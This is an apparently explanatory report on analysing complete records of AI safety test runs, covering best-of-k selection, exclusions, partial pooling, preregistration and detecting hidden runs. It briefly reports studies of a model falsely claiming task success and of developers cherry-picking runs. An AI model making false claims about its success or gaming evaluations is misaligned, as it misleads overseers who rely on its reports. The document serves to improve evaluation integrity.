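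Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a specific statement about how to make chlorine gas, because that takes little computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out this limitation and offers a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less computation, by steering the model towards harm so that rare answers turn up more often. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5.

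The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test requests come from the same population as users' requests. Attackers who adapt to the model violate the second assumption, and nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of billions of requests.

The forecasts can fail on real prompts. In a later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250, was too low by a factor of about 60.

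They explain that the line may curve upwards, or that users may send a dangerous kind of request too rare to appear in the test. Forecasters cannot predict the second problem if a model's scores on common requests say little about its scores on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error much less, by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model.

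## How should a complete record of attempts be analysed?

Suppose the developer in the invented test hands over the logs of all 20 runs. An analyst now has 10,000 graded answers instead of one score, and the developer can no longer pick a lucky run. But the developer could still get the number it wants by arguing that some of the attempts shouldn't count.

### Which attempts count

An attempt may be evidence about the model's failure rate, and it may also have given the developer another chance of a lucky score. A run on an old checkpoint is poor evidence about the released model. But if the developer released the checkpoint that scored best, the old run still counts towards k, the number of runs used when correcting for best-of-k reporting. The record should therefore list every attempt, including those left out of the failure-rate estimate.

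| Attempt | Does it go into the estimate of the failure rate? | Was it a chance of a lucky score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | No, if the team labelled it a pilot beforehand and used requests that aren't in the final test | No, on the same conditions |
| Run with a software fault | Only the answers that the fault didn't affect, plus the reruns | Yes, if anyone saw the score before looking for the fault |
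| Run broken off | Yes, with every finished answer | Yes |
| Run with a changed prompt | Yes, but as a separate configuration | Yes, if the developer could have reported it |
| Run on a superseded model version | Not for the released version | Yes, if the scores influenced which version the developer released |

Labelling a run as a pilot is useful only if the team does it before the run starts. The international network's guide recommends tagging each log as a debugging, development or final test run. If the software dates the tags, any relabelling would leave a record.

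Software faults are a legitimate reason to exclude a run. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practitioners' records, Jarmak (2026) finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. Teams tend to look for faults only after a bad score, so someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide from a description of the fault whether it disqualifies a run. The same decision should apply to every run with that fault.

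Leaving out runs that were stopped early can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the developer saves money by stopping a run as soon as it reaches 16 harmful answers, because it can then no longer pass. If the true failure rate is 4%, about 85% of runs would end early, and the completed runs would have an average failure rate of 2.7%. If the analyst also counts the finished answers from the stopped runs, the overall failure rate returns to about 4%.

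Medical researchers have a strict rule for handling exclusions, called intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them, even those who stopped taking the drug. If the sickest patients tend to stop, leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is. The rule only partly applies to safety tests. Trials assign patients at random, which makes the groups comparable, but nobody assigns runs to configurations at random. A patient also has a real outcome even if something goes wrong at the clinic, while a run with a broken judge may have measured nothing. Trials often report a second analysis of only the patients who followed the protocol, and developers can copy this practice directly by reporting the result with and without exclusions.

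For example, suppose the 20 runs contain 400 harmful answers, and the developer excludes three runs, with 24, 26 and 27 harmful answers, because of a judge fault. The failure rate is 4.0% with those runs and 3.8% without them. Both rates are over the 3% limit, so readers don't need to settle whether the exclusion was fair.

Individual missing answers need the same treatment. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 harmful answers hit a time limit and the measured rate fell from 5% to 3.1%. An analyst who doesn't know what the missing answers contained can count them all as harmless, which gives 3.0%, and then all as harmful, which gives 5.0%. The true rate on the test must lie between those two figures.

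### Pooling the 20 runs

The simplest way to analyse all 20 runs is to pool them. Together they contain 400 harmful answers in 10,000, a failure rate of 4%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points and a 95% interval from 3.6% to 4.4%. That whole interval is above the 3% limit, so the model did not meet it. The published run alone had 14 harmful answers in 500 and an interval from 1.4% to 4.2%, which was too wide to tell whether the model met the limit.

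That interval is correct only because every answer in the invented test is independent. The model that fails half the time on 40 of the 500 requests and never on the rest could produce the same 400 harmful answers, but two intervals would then be correct. One runs from 3.7% to 4.3% and applies to these 500 requests, and the other runs from 2.8% to 5.2% and applies to all requests of the same kind. With the second interval, the developer could still argue that the true rate is under 3%.

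*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and estimates both for 22 leading models on three capability tests. According to NIST's summary, the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

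Milletarì and Kundu simulated what happens when an analyst treats repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks. They gave 20 tasks random success probabilities and drew 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure for the wider population of tasks was 7.3. The incorrect figure kept shrinking as they added attempts, up to 100 per task, but the correct one couldn't shrink much because there were still only 20 tasks.

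Their November 2026 framework applies the same calculation at each level of a hierarchy. An analyst first averages the attempts at each task, then the tasks in each scenario (such as retail or banking), then the scenarios. At the top level, each scenario counts as one unit, however many attempts it contains. A test with five scenarios therefore gives only a rough idea of how the agent would do in a sixth. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts also can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

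### When the runs have different configurations

So far all 20 runs have had the same configuration. Real records cover many configurations unevenly, because developers do most of their exploratory runs around whatever they are tuning at the time.

Suppose the developer made 16 of the 20 runs while improving the system prompt for its app, and the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time (160 in 8,000). The other four runs used the API with no system prompt, and the rate was 12% (240 in 2,000). Pooling all the runs gives 400 harmful answers in 10,000, or 4%, with an interval of 3.6% to 4.4%, but neither app users nor API users face a failure rate of 4%. The pooled rate depends on how many runs the developer made in each setting. If it had spent another week tuning the prompt, it would have added more runs with the lower rate, and the pooled rate would have fallen without any change in the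 model.

To estimate how often users will get a harmful answer, the analyst should weight each configuration's rate by its expected share of use. If 30% of requests will come through the API, the estimate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.0%, which is outside the pooled interval. If 70% will, the estimate is 9.0%. The developer should publish the separate rates and the weights so that readers who expect different use can recalculate the estimate. An average should not be used to support a claim about deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose the API.

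A pooled result can also hide effects in opposite directions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 graded answers. One scaffold, which splits a task among several calls to the model, lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 points. On questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

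Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is too wide to show that such scores are worthless, but a score whose reliability is this uncertain is a poor basis for a release decision.

### Partial pooling

Keeping every configuration separate is also a problem because some will have very few answers. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the configurations have different failure rates scattered around a common average, and it estimates the average, the scatter and the individual rates together. The simplest version of the calculation has three steps.

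1. Calculate the score $y_j$ of each configuration $j$ and its standard error $s_j$.
2. Estimate the standard deviation $\tau$ of the true rates. The scores differ partly by chance, so take the variance of the scores and subtract the average of $s_j^2$.
3. Pull each score towards the average $\mu$, and pull it harder the less data it has:

$$\hat{\theta}_j = w_j\, y_j + (1-w_j)\,\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_j^2}$$

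This is called partial pooling. If $\tau$ is zero, the configurations don't differ and every estimate equals the average, which is complete pooling. If $\tau$ is very large, the estimates are almost the same as the original scores.

Suppose a developer tries a dozen similar prompts whose failure rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and one prompt scores 2%. How much of that prompt's difference from the average is luck depends on how much data the 2% is based on.

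| Harmful answers with this prompt | Score | Weight on the score | Estimate after partial pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.21 | 3.6% |
| 10 of 500 | 2% | 0.57 | 2.9% |
| 40 of 2,000 | 2% | 0.84 | 2.3% |

Partial pooling removes much of the advantage of picking the best prompt. This works only if the record is complete, because dropping the bad runs would lower the average that the model pulls the remaining estimates towards.

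Partial pooling can also hide a danger. If 5 of 50 answers with some prompt were harmful, the score is 10%, but the estimate after partial pooling is only 4.7%. That estimate is sensible if the prompts are alike, but much too low if this one contains a phrase that switches off the model's caution. Analysts should print the raw scores next to the adjusted ones, and should pool only configurations that they had no reason to rank beforehand. The app and the API in the example above fail this condition, but a statistical model can still include both if it has a separate term for the difference between them and pools only the prompts within each.

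Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, set out a fuller version for AI testing, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. If configuration or subject area $j$ has $n_j$ answers, of which $c_j$ are successes, the core of the model is

$$c_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma)$$

Using the logarithm of the odds prevents intervals from extending below 0% or above 100%, as they can in the simple version. The model is Bayesian, so the analyst also supplies priors for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the software returns a range of plausible values for each quantity. The analyst can add further levels for models, subject areas and tests within them. *HiBayES* is also a free program that works on Inspect's logs, so a developer that uses Inspect already has the data in the right form.

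One of their examples shows how uneven amounts of data distort a pooled score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with about 47% correct and 6,768 reasoning questions with about 84% correct. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model puts the overall figure midway between the two scores and gives it a wide interval, because results in two areas are little evidence of how Claude would score in a third.

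The priors deserve attention, though. In that example, the prior for the spread between areas favours differences of around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but the two areas turned out to be 1.8 apart. This hardly mattered with thousands of answers, but with only 20 per area the prior would have pulled two very different results close together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking beforehand what results the priors imply. A safety report should also show how the estimates change under a wider prior.

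The rule for declaring two models equivalent is harder to defend. It counts two models as equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. A model tested on only 20 requests would have an interval so wide that it would count as equivalent to almost any other model. A non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance is a much more reliable way to support a claim that a new model is no less safe.

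Keller and colleagues use a closely related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. In their data it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. It also splits the variance by source. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks, word problems about tables and problems in formal logic. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table task, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more in the logic score, while adding new questions would reduce it more in the table score.

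### Showing every defensible configuration

A hierarchical model still produces a few numbers that depend on the analyst's choices. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst instead lists the choices that a reasonable person could have made differently and publishes the results for every combination. A specification curve shows these results from lowest to highest and marks which choices produced each one.

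*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) provides the material for a small complete record of attempts. Yorke took answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. She had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers with eight sets of instructions, running each set at least twice. A score above 50 means that GPT-4.1 mini beat o3-mini.

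| Average score | Criteria | What the judge writes | Task description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49.4 | Original | Verdict only | None |
| 49.5 | Accuracy first | Verdict only | None |
| 49.7 | Accuracy first | Verdict only | Coding |
| 49.9 | Original | Verdict only | Coding |
| 53.0 | Accuracy first | Reasoning, then verdict | None |
| 53.1 | Accuracy first | Reasoning, then verdict | Coding |
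| 53.5 | Original | Reasoning, then verdict | None |
| 53.9 | Original | Reasoning, then verdict | Coding |

The eight scores fall into two groups, and only the setting in the third column distinguishes them. GPT-4.1 mini is ahead when the judge reasons first and about level when it doesn't, mostly because the judge declares many more ties without reasoning first (43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5% under the original criteria). Averaging all eight scores would give about 51.5, which none of the setups produced.

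Larger curves quickly become hard to read. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies the method to computational social science, reanalyses one study with 960 combinations of choices and needs six charts to show them. Gringras listed 29 choices that could have affected his results. His main curve varies three of them (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers), giving 18 combinations. An exploratory curve varies nine, giving 384.

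Support from 90% of combinations does not make a claim 90% likely to be true, because many combinations are near copies of each other, and an analyst can raise the share by adding more copies. The list should also contain only defensible choices. Gringras found that grading refusals by keywords instead of with a model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. Adding keyword grading to the curve would make the results look fragile because of a bad grading method.

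For a safety limit, the most useful analysis is usually the simplest, which is to check whether every defensible configuration stays below the limit. If they all do, the claim doesn't depend on the choice of configuration. If some don't, the developer should name them, as with the API in the example.

### The least a report should contain

Few readers will fit a hierarchical model, but in half a page a developer can give them enough to check the main claim. The table shows what the hypothetical developer would publish for its 16 runs with the app's prompt and its four runs through the API.

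| What to report | The invented developer's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number of attempts | 20 complete runs of 500 requests, two pilots of five requests, none broken off |
| Every run's score | Harmful answers with the app's prompt: 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 16. Through the API: 51, 58, 63, 68 |
| Selection rule | No run selected. The main figure is the average weighted by expected use (70% app, 30% API), as decided before the first run |
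| Exclusions | Both pilots, which used other requests. Including them would not change any figure by more than 0.1 points |
| Variance by source | 10 points between the two configurations. Standard deviation between runs of 0.6 points (app) and 1.5 points (API). Differences between judges not measured |

The last entry matters as much as the numbers, because a developer that used only one judge cannot tell how much the choice of judge contributed. Leaving the entry out would suggest that the choice contributed nothing.

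Yorke recommends reporting the change in the average score, how many items changed result under each alternative setup, and how many changed when the same setup was rerun. The item counts matter to anyone who relies on individual verdicts, for example to flag answers for review. The rerun count is needed to interpret the other one, because putting accuracy first changed the result on 26.9% of prompts, but rerunning the original instructions changed 21.2%. Rerunning the verdict-only setups changed only 2.0% to 7.0%, so every setup needs its own rerun.

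A half-page summary also needs supporting logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should release the logs of their internal tests by default, with controlled access when the content is sensitive.

### What to do with two or three runs

Analysing existing runs is cheap, but making more may be expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars, and many developers will have only two or three runs.

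With only two runs, the totals are almost useless for estimating noise. Suppose two runs of 500 requests each give 17 and 23 harmful answers, or 3.4% and 4.6%. The textbook 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 12.7, giving 4.0% plus or minus 7.6 percentage points.

The individual answers are much more informative. Suppose that 10 requests got a harmful answer in both runs, 7 only in the first and 13 only in the second. The runs disagree on 20 of the 500 requests, or 4%. Two independent answers to a request with failure probability $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the disagreement rate, 0.02, estimates the prediction variance. The average of the two runs then has a standard error of √(0.02 / 1,000), or 0.45 points, and the interval for these 500 requests runs from 3.1% to 4.9%. For all requests of this kind, the analyst averages each request's two results and calculates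 the standard error from the spread of the 500 averages, which gives 0.75 points and an interval from 2.5% to 5.5%. Two runs are therefore enough for a usable interval if the developer kept the individual answers.

Testing two configurations, such as two prompts or two judges, can show that the choice matters, but not how much a third would differ. The developer can borrow an estimate of the spread from an earlier model's record, and say so, or limit the claim to the configurations it tested. With money for four runs, running two configurations twice each is probably better than running one four times, since it gives some idea of the variation both between configurations and between repeated runs.

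Hierarchical models help most when there are many tasks with a few attempts at each. Luettgau and colleagues analysed several models on GAIA, a test of 165 agent tasks, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A standard model in which success rates cluster around an average fitted these data worse than a beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary more freely. The UK AI Security Institute argues that such methods can reduce the amount of data a test needs, and potentially its cost. But they can't replace information that nobody collected, and some of the tools are still new. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes software that calculates intervals from several runs, but doesn't yet report whether those intervals have been validated.

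A developer can also decide how many answers to sample while the test is running. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes sampling until the interval is as narrow as the tester specified in advance. This is much better than stopping when the score looks good, but it still introduces a slight bias when failures are rare, because a run that happens to start with few harmful answers has a narrower interval and so ends sooner. Setting a minimum number of answers would keep a lucky start from ending the test early.

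## Does disclosing every attempt change the conclusions?

The analyses of a complete record assume that the developer discloses every attempt. Doing so takes effort and may be embarrassing, so it matters how much disclosure changes the conclusions. Medicine has one nearly ideal comparison, because a regulator kept the full set of results while journals published a selection.

### The same trials in two archives

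To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. The registered protocol fixes the methods in advance, and the company must later submit the results and raw data, whether or not it publishes them. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each one.

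The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as not positive and 11 as if they had been positive, and did not publish the remaining 22. A doctor who read all the journals would have found positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA had judged 38 of 74 positive, or 51%.

The drugs beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. Unpublished trials explain roughly 0.06 of the gap, because the published trials averaged 0.37 in the FDA's figures. The rest comes from how the papers presented their results. In the 11 misleading papers, the main outcome named in the protocol was not statistically significant. Nine of them left that outcome out, and two put a better result ahead of it.

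This is good evidence that selective reporting caused the gap, since both archives draw on the same trials and differences in drugs, patients or years can't explain it. But it doesn't show whether companies never submitted the bad results or journals rejected them. The full record still showed that the drugs work better than placebo, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.35 for the average effect, but disclosure lowered the estimate by about a quarter. A safety claim that depends on staying under a limit could easily fail after a change of that size.

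### Before and after registration

Public registries let outsiders see what a trial planned to measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 on, when all the trials were in a public registry before publication, 2 of 25 did.

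The data can't show whether registration caused this change, because every later trial was registered in advance, no earlier one was, and other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. In their list of trials, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the registry opened in 2000, so registration could have fixed the main outcome of those trials before publication, but not before the work began.

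The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials themselves. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in almost half of the trials, not far from the earlier rate of 57%.

Psychology went further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the first hypotheses in 71 registered reports with those in 152 ordinary papers.

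| Comparison | Positive results, less disclosure | Positive results, more disclosure | What else could explain the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antidepressants, journals and FDA files | 94% | 51% | Little, because both draw on the same trials |
| Large heart trials, before and after 2000 | 57% | 8% | Better ordinary care, more involvement by the funder |
| Psychology, ordinary papers and registered reports | 96% | 44% | Researchers may use the new format for ideas they doubt |

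Registered reports fix the plan in advance and also prevent the journal from rejecting a study because its result is disappointing. Fixing the plan may do less on its own. Psychologists compared 193 ordinary preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered ones. However, the preregistered studies had larger samples, which detect real effects more often, and the additional true positives could have hidden some reduction in false positives.

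### Rules that nobody checks

A registry is useful only if somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for new trials in five leading medical journals that had all endorsed a standard for correct reporting. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, a study of the review process, the project covered 67 trials. Their papers left out 354 planned outcomes and silently added 357 new ones, more than five of each per trial. (These counts include minor outcomes as well as main ones.)

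The team's companion paper, also called *COMPare*, reports that the journals published 23 of the 58 letters of correction the team sent them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish letters. Anyone could have found the discrepancies in the registries and protocols, but the journals hadn't caught them before publication.

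Registration often comes late, too. Investigators registered many of the older heart trials only after publishing the results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) updates the 2008 study and notes that many journals that require registration still publish trials that broke the rule. A 2007 US law also requires companies to report results, but the authorities had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

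Even so, the update found that reporting had improved. Among 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journal articles exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. New rules probably helped, but lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants may also have contributed.

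Two of the newer trials show how a company can publish bad results and still hide them. Neither trial found a significant benefit. The published paper pooled them and departed from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, and the pooled result was significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the same two trials, the result was not significant (p = 0.27). A developer could do the same with two failed safety runs by merging them and changing the rule for missing answers.

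### A plan for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration protects a medical trial because researchers register their plan before the patients take the drug. A language model can be tested as soon as it is released, so a researcher can try 50 prompts, pick the best and only then register a plan to use that prompt.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register the exact prompts, settings and statistical tests, and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the analysis on the first eligible model to come out. Because that model had not been released when they registered the plan, they can't have tuned the method to it.

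They tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models said whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so they took the true share of AI reviews to be zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

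The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations nudged the model, for example by suggesting that polished wording is a sign of AI. Others changed the temperature or put ten items into one prompt. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model using it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model. The last row of the table is a calculation from their published results.

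| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked, because they failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% interval for the share blocked | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Worked again on the next model | 26% | 27% |
| Success rate of all usable combinations of model and configuration | 12% | 24% |

In the last two rows, a configuration that had distorted one model on the food diaries distorted the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for configurations in general. Committing in advance therefore removed nearly all of the advantage of picking. On the peer reviews, picking still roughly doubled the chance of a false result. The protocol can't reduce errors that would occur without any picking, and these were common here partly because the thresholds were low. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%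 on the food diaries, and only two of the 184 usable combinations reached that.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, when 14 of the 20 models were already out, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had manipulated the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

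A researcher who chose the configuration strategically, such as by registering the one that had worked most often so far, was still blocked at least 60% of the time. Restricting the plan to one company's models lowered that minimum to 50%, though this figure is based on few cases. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a real effect, with the second day lower more often, the next model confirmed it about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

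Waiting for a newer model without committing to a configuration wouldn't work as well. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher could look for one that worked.

A developer can't use the protocol directly to test its own model, because its safety claim is about that model, not the next one. But it could use the protocol to choose the judge, by registering its grading instructions and then grading with the first suitable model released afterwards. New judges can be stricter or more lenient than old ones, as Sunkavalli's essay experiment showed, so the developer would have to regrade any earlier model's answers with the same judge before comparing the models.

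### When the plan is binding

Several preregistered evaluations in 2026 produced results their authors had not hoped for. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know whether a model that reads part of a worked solution can tell if the final answer will be right. They first had to show that the model's judgements were repeatable, using thresholds they had fixed in advance, and they never reached the main question.

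In one campaign, the model rated four solutions to each arithmetic problem. The researchers required the ranking to correlate at 0.90 or more when they repeated the request, but the median correlation was 0.40. In the other campaign, they repeated 100 requests the next day, byte for byte, and required the same ranking of ten candidates in 99 cases, but got it in 78. In both campaigns, every request had gone through and every technical check had passed.

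The researchers could have made the second result look better by changing the measure. The top-ranked candidate was the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. The model would have looked almost stable on either measure, but the researchers reported a failure because the plan had ruled out changing the measure.

The plan was poor, however. In about 84% of the arithmetic problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. Zhu and Zhang calculate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's requests would have shown that neither threshold could be met. Preregistration stopped them from moving the thresholds but couldn't make them sensible. Developers should therefore measure how noisy their judge is before they commit to a limit.

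The follow-up experiments, also preregistered, narrowed down the cause. Agreement was about 80% whether the researchers repeated a request on the same day or on another, so the overnight wait had made no difference. They also tried the remedy described earlier, running a model on their own server with calculations designed not to depend on the batch. This helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose more than eightfold when it was busy.

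In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) built a text adventure to test whether a model makes false claims about its own success. The model explores a set of sites, then declares its quest complete, impossible or undecided. The game ends automatically if the model wins, so any declaration that the quest is complete must be false. On six solvable versions of the game, the model gave false verdicts in 18 of 59 games. After Bronder added one sentence explaining what counts as winning, it gave false verdicts in 0 of 58.

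Much of the apparent dishonesty in the first version was probably confusion about the rules. The sentence also changed how the model played. Only 10 of the 58 games with it reached a verdict, compared with 43 of 59 without it, so the second result is a weak test of what the model says when it gives a verdict.

Bronder had also predicted that a heroic style of narration would lead to more unsupported claims than a plain one. The heroic narrator and the plain one, which wrote like a work log, each produced 19 in 60 games. Looking at the data afterwards, Bronder noticed that any narrative style seemed to double the rate compared with none. Without a plan on file, Bronder could easily have presented this as the original hypothesis. The paper labels it an idea for a future test.

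The plans were not equally strong. Bronder wrote the first one during the run but before reading any results, and the paper discloses this. Xu and Chen (2026) applied a stricter standard in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, which reports four preregistered studies of the software and settings around a model. In the fourth, they failed to record some file fingerprints before the first replication call, so they present all of that study's results as descriptive, not as tests of their hypotheses.

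Xu and Chen also found a fault that neither a plan nor a list of runs will catch, because runs that share it can agree perfectly. A small model seemed to improve, and the improvement held up on fresh data, but an audit then found that the software had been sending the model the reference answers. When they deliberately inserted known faults, repeating the test through the same software reproduced the distortion in 9 of 20 cases.

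### What a plan adds to a record

A complete record shows how many attempts there were, and a preregistration shows what the developer intended to do with them.

The invented developer's plan gave the API a weight of 30%, which put the overall failure rate at 5.0%. Without a plan, the developer could look at the results (2% on the app and 12% through the API), decide that only 5% of requests will come through the API, and announce a rate of 2.5%, under its 3% limit. Readers would see all 20 runs and might doubt the weights, but they couldn't show that the developer chose them after seeing the scores.

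Suppose the developer registers a plan for a single run, but does 20 and presents the best as the planned one. As in the earlier example, a model over the limit will almost certainly pass, and the published result will match the plan. Only a record of all the runs would reveal the other 19.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template in which researchers report the exact prompts, model versions and rules for excluding answers, along with how many prompts and models they tried before settling on the plan. Vaccaro shows why this is needed with a test of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen just before. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

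### How could an outsider know that nothing is missing?

The usual tools are better at showing that a record is unaltered than that it is complete. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If a developer publishes the hashes of its logs, it can't edit them later without the change being detectable. Zhu and Zhang's software wrote an entry before and after every request, with hashes of what it sent and received. But published hashes don't show whether the developer left out other logs.

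Timestamps have a similar gap, since they can't rule out an earlier run that nobody logged. Each of Bronder's logs identifies the version of the code that produced it, and the second plan entered the project's files 18 seconds before the main run started. Someone would have to fabricate hours of game transcripts to fake that order, but could have left an earlier run out of the logs. Thomas and colleagues' protocol rules out earlier runs by outsiders, because they can't have run anything on an unreleased model, but the company building the model could have.

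To detect missing runs, an outsider needs a count that the developer doesn't control. Zhu and Zhang's software counted each request before sending it, including retries and failed connections. If an outside body kept such a counter, an abandoned run would show up as requests with no reported result. If another company provides the judge model, its bills could serve the same purpose. Twenty reported runs of 500 requests each should produce about 10,000 grading requests. If the company billed for 40,000, the developer would have to explain the other 30,000. Some may have an innocent explanation, such as work on another project.

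Each of these checks can be evaded.

| How an attempt could stay out of the record | What might reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| The developer deletes the log of a bad run | Run numbers or hashes lodged with an outsider before each run |
| It uses another account, or its own machines and judge | A provider's count across all accounts, or an inspection of the machines |
| It registers several plans privately and publishes one | A registry that makes every plan public after a set time |
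| It tries the requests on a nearly identical checkpoint | A record that covers every checkpoint, not only the released one |
| Staff try the requests by hand in a chat window | Probably nothing, unless the requests are secret |

Thomas and colleagues discuss the problem of private plans and note that one registry already blocks near-duplicates, while another makes plans public after an embargo. The FDA's files, by contrast, were so complete because companies needed its approval to sell their drugs and the agency received each protocol before the trial began.

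An independent tester can also make hidden attempts less useful to the developer. Suppose the tester writes 500 new requests, chooses the judge and settings in advance, runs the test once and publishes the result whatever it is. The developer's earlier runs on other requests then give it no extra chances of a lucky score. Those runs would help only if they led to a safer model or taught the model to handle requests like these.

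## Which safety claims does a complete record strengthen?

If outsiders can check that a developer's record includes every attempt, how much the record strengthens a safety claim depends on the claim. The table gives the strongest wording the evidence justifies for five common claims, using numbers from the worked examples below.

| Claim | One reported run, number of runs unknown | Reported run, number of runs disclosed | Complete record |
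| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The failure rate is below 3% | In one run, 5 of 500 answers were harmful | The rate is below 3%, after correction for 20 runs | The rate is about 2%, and below 2.3%, in this configuration |
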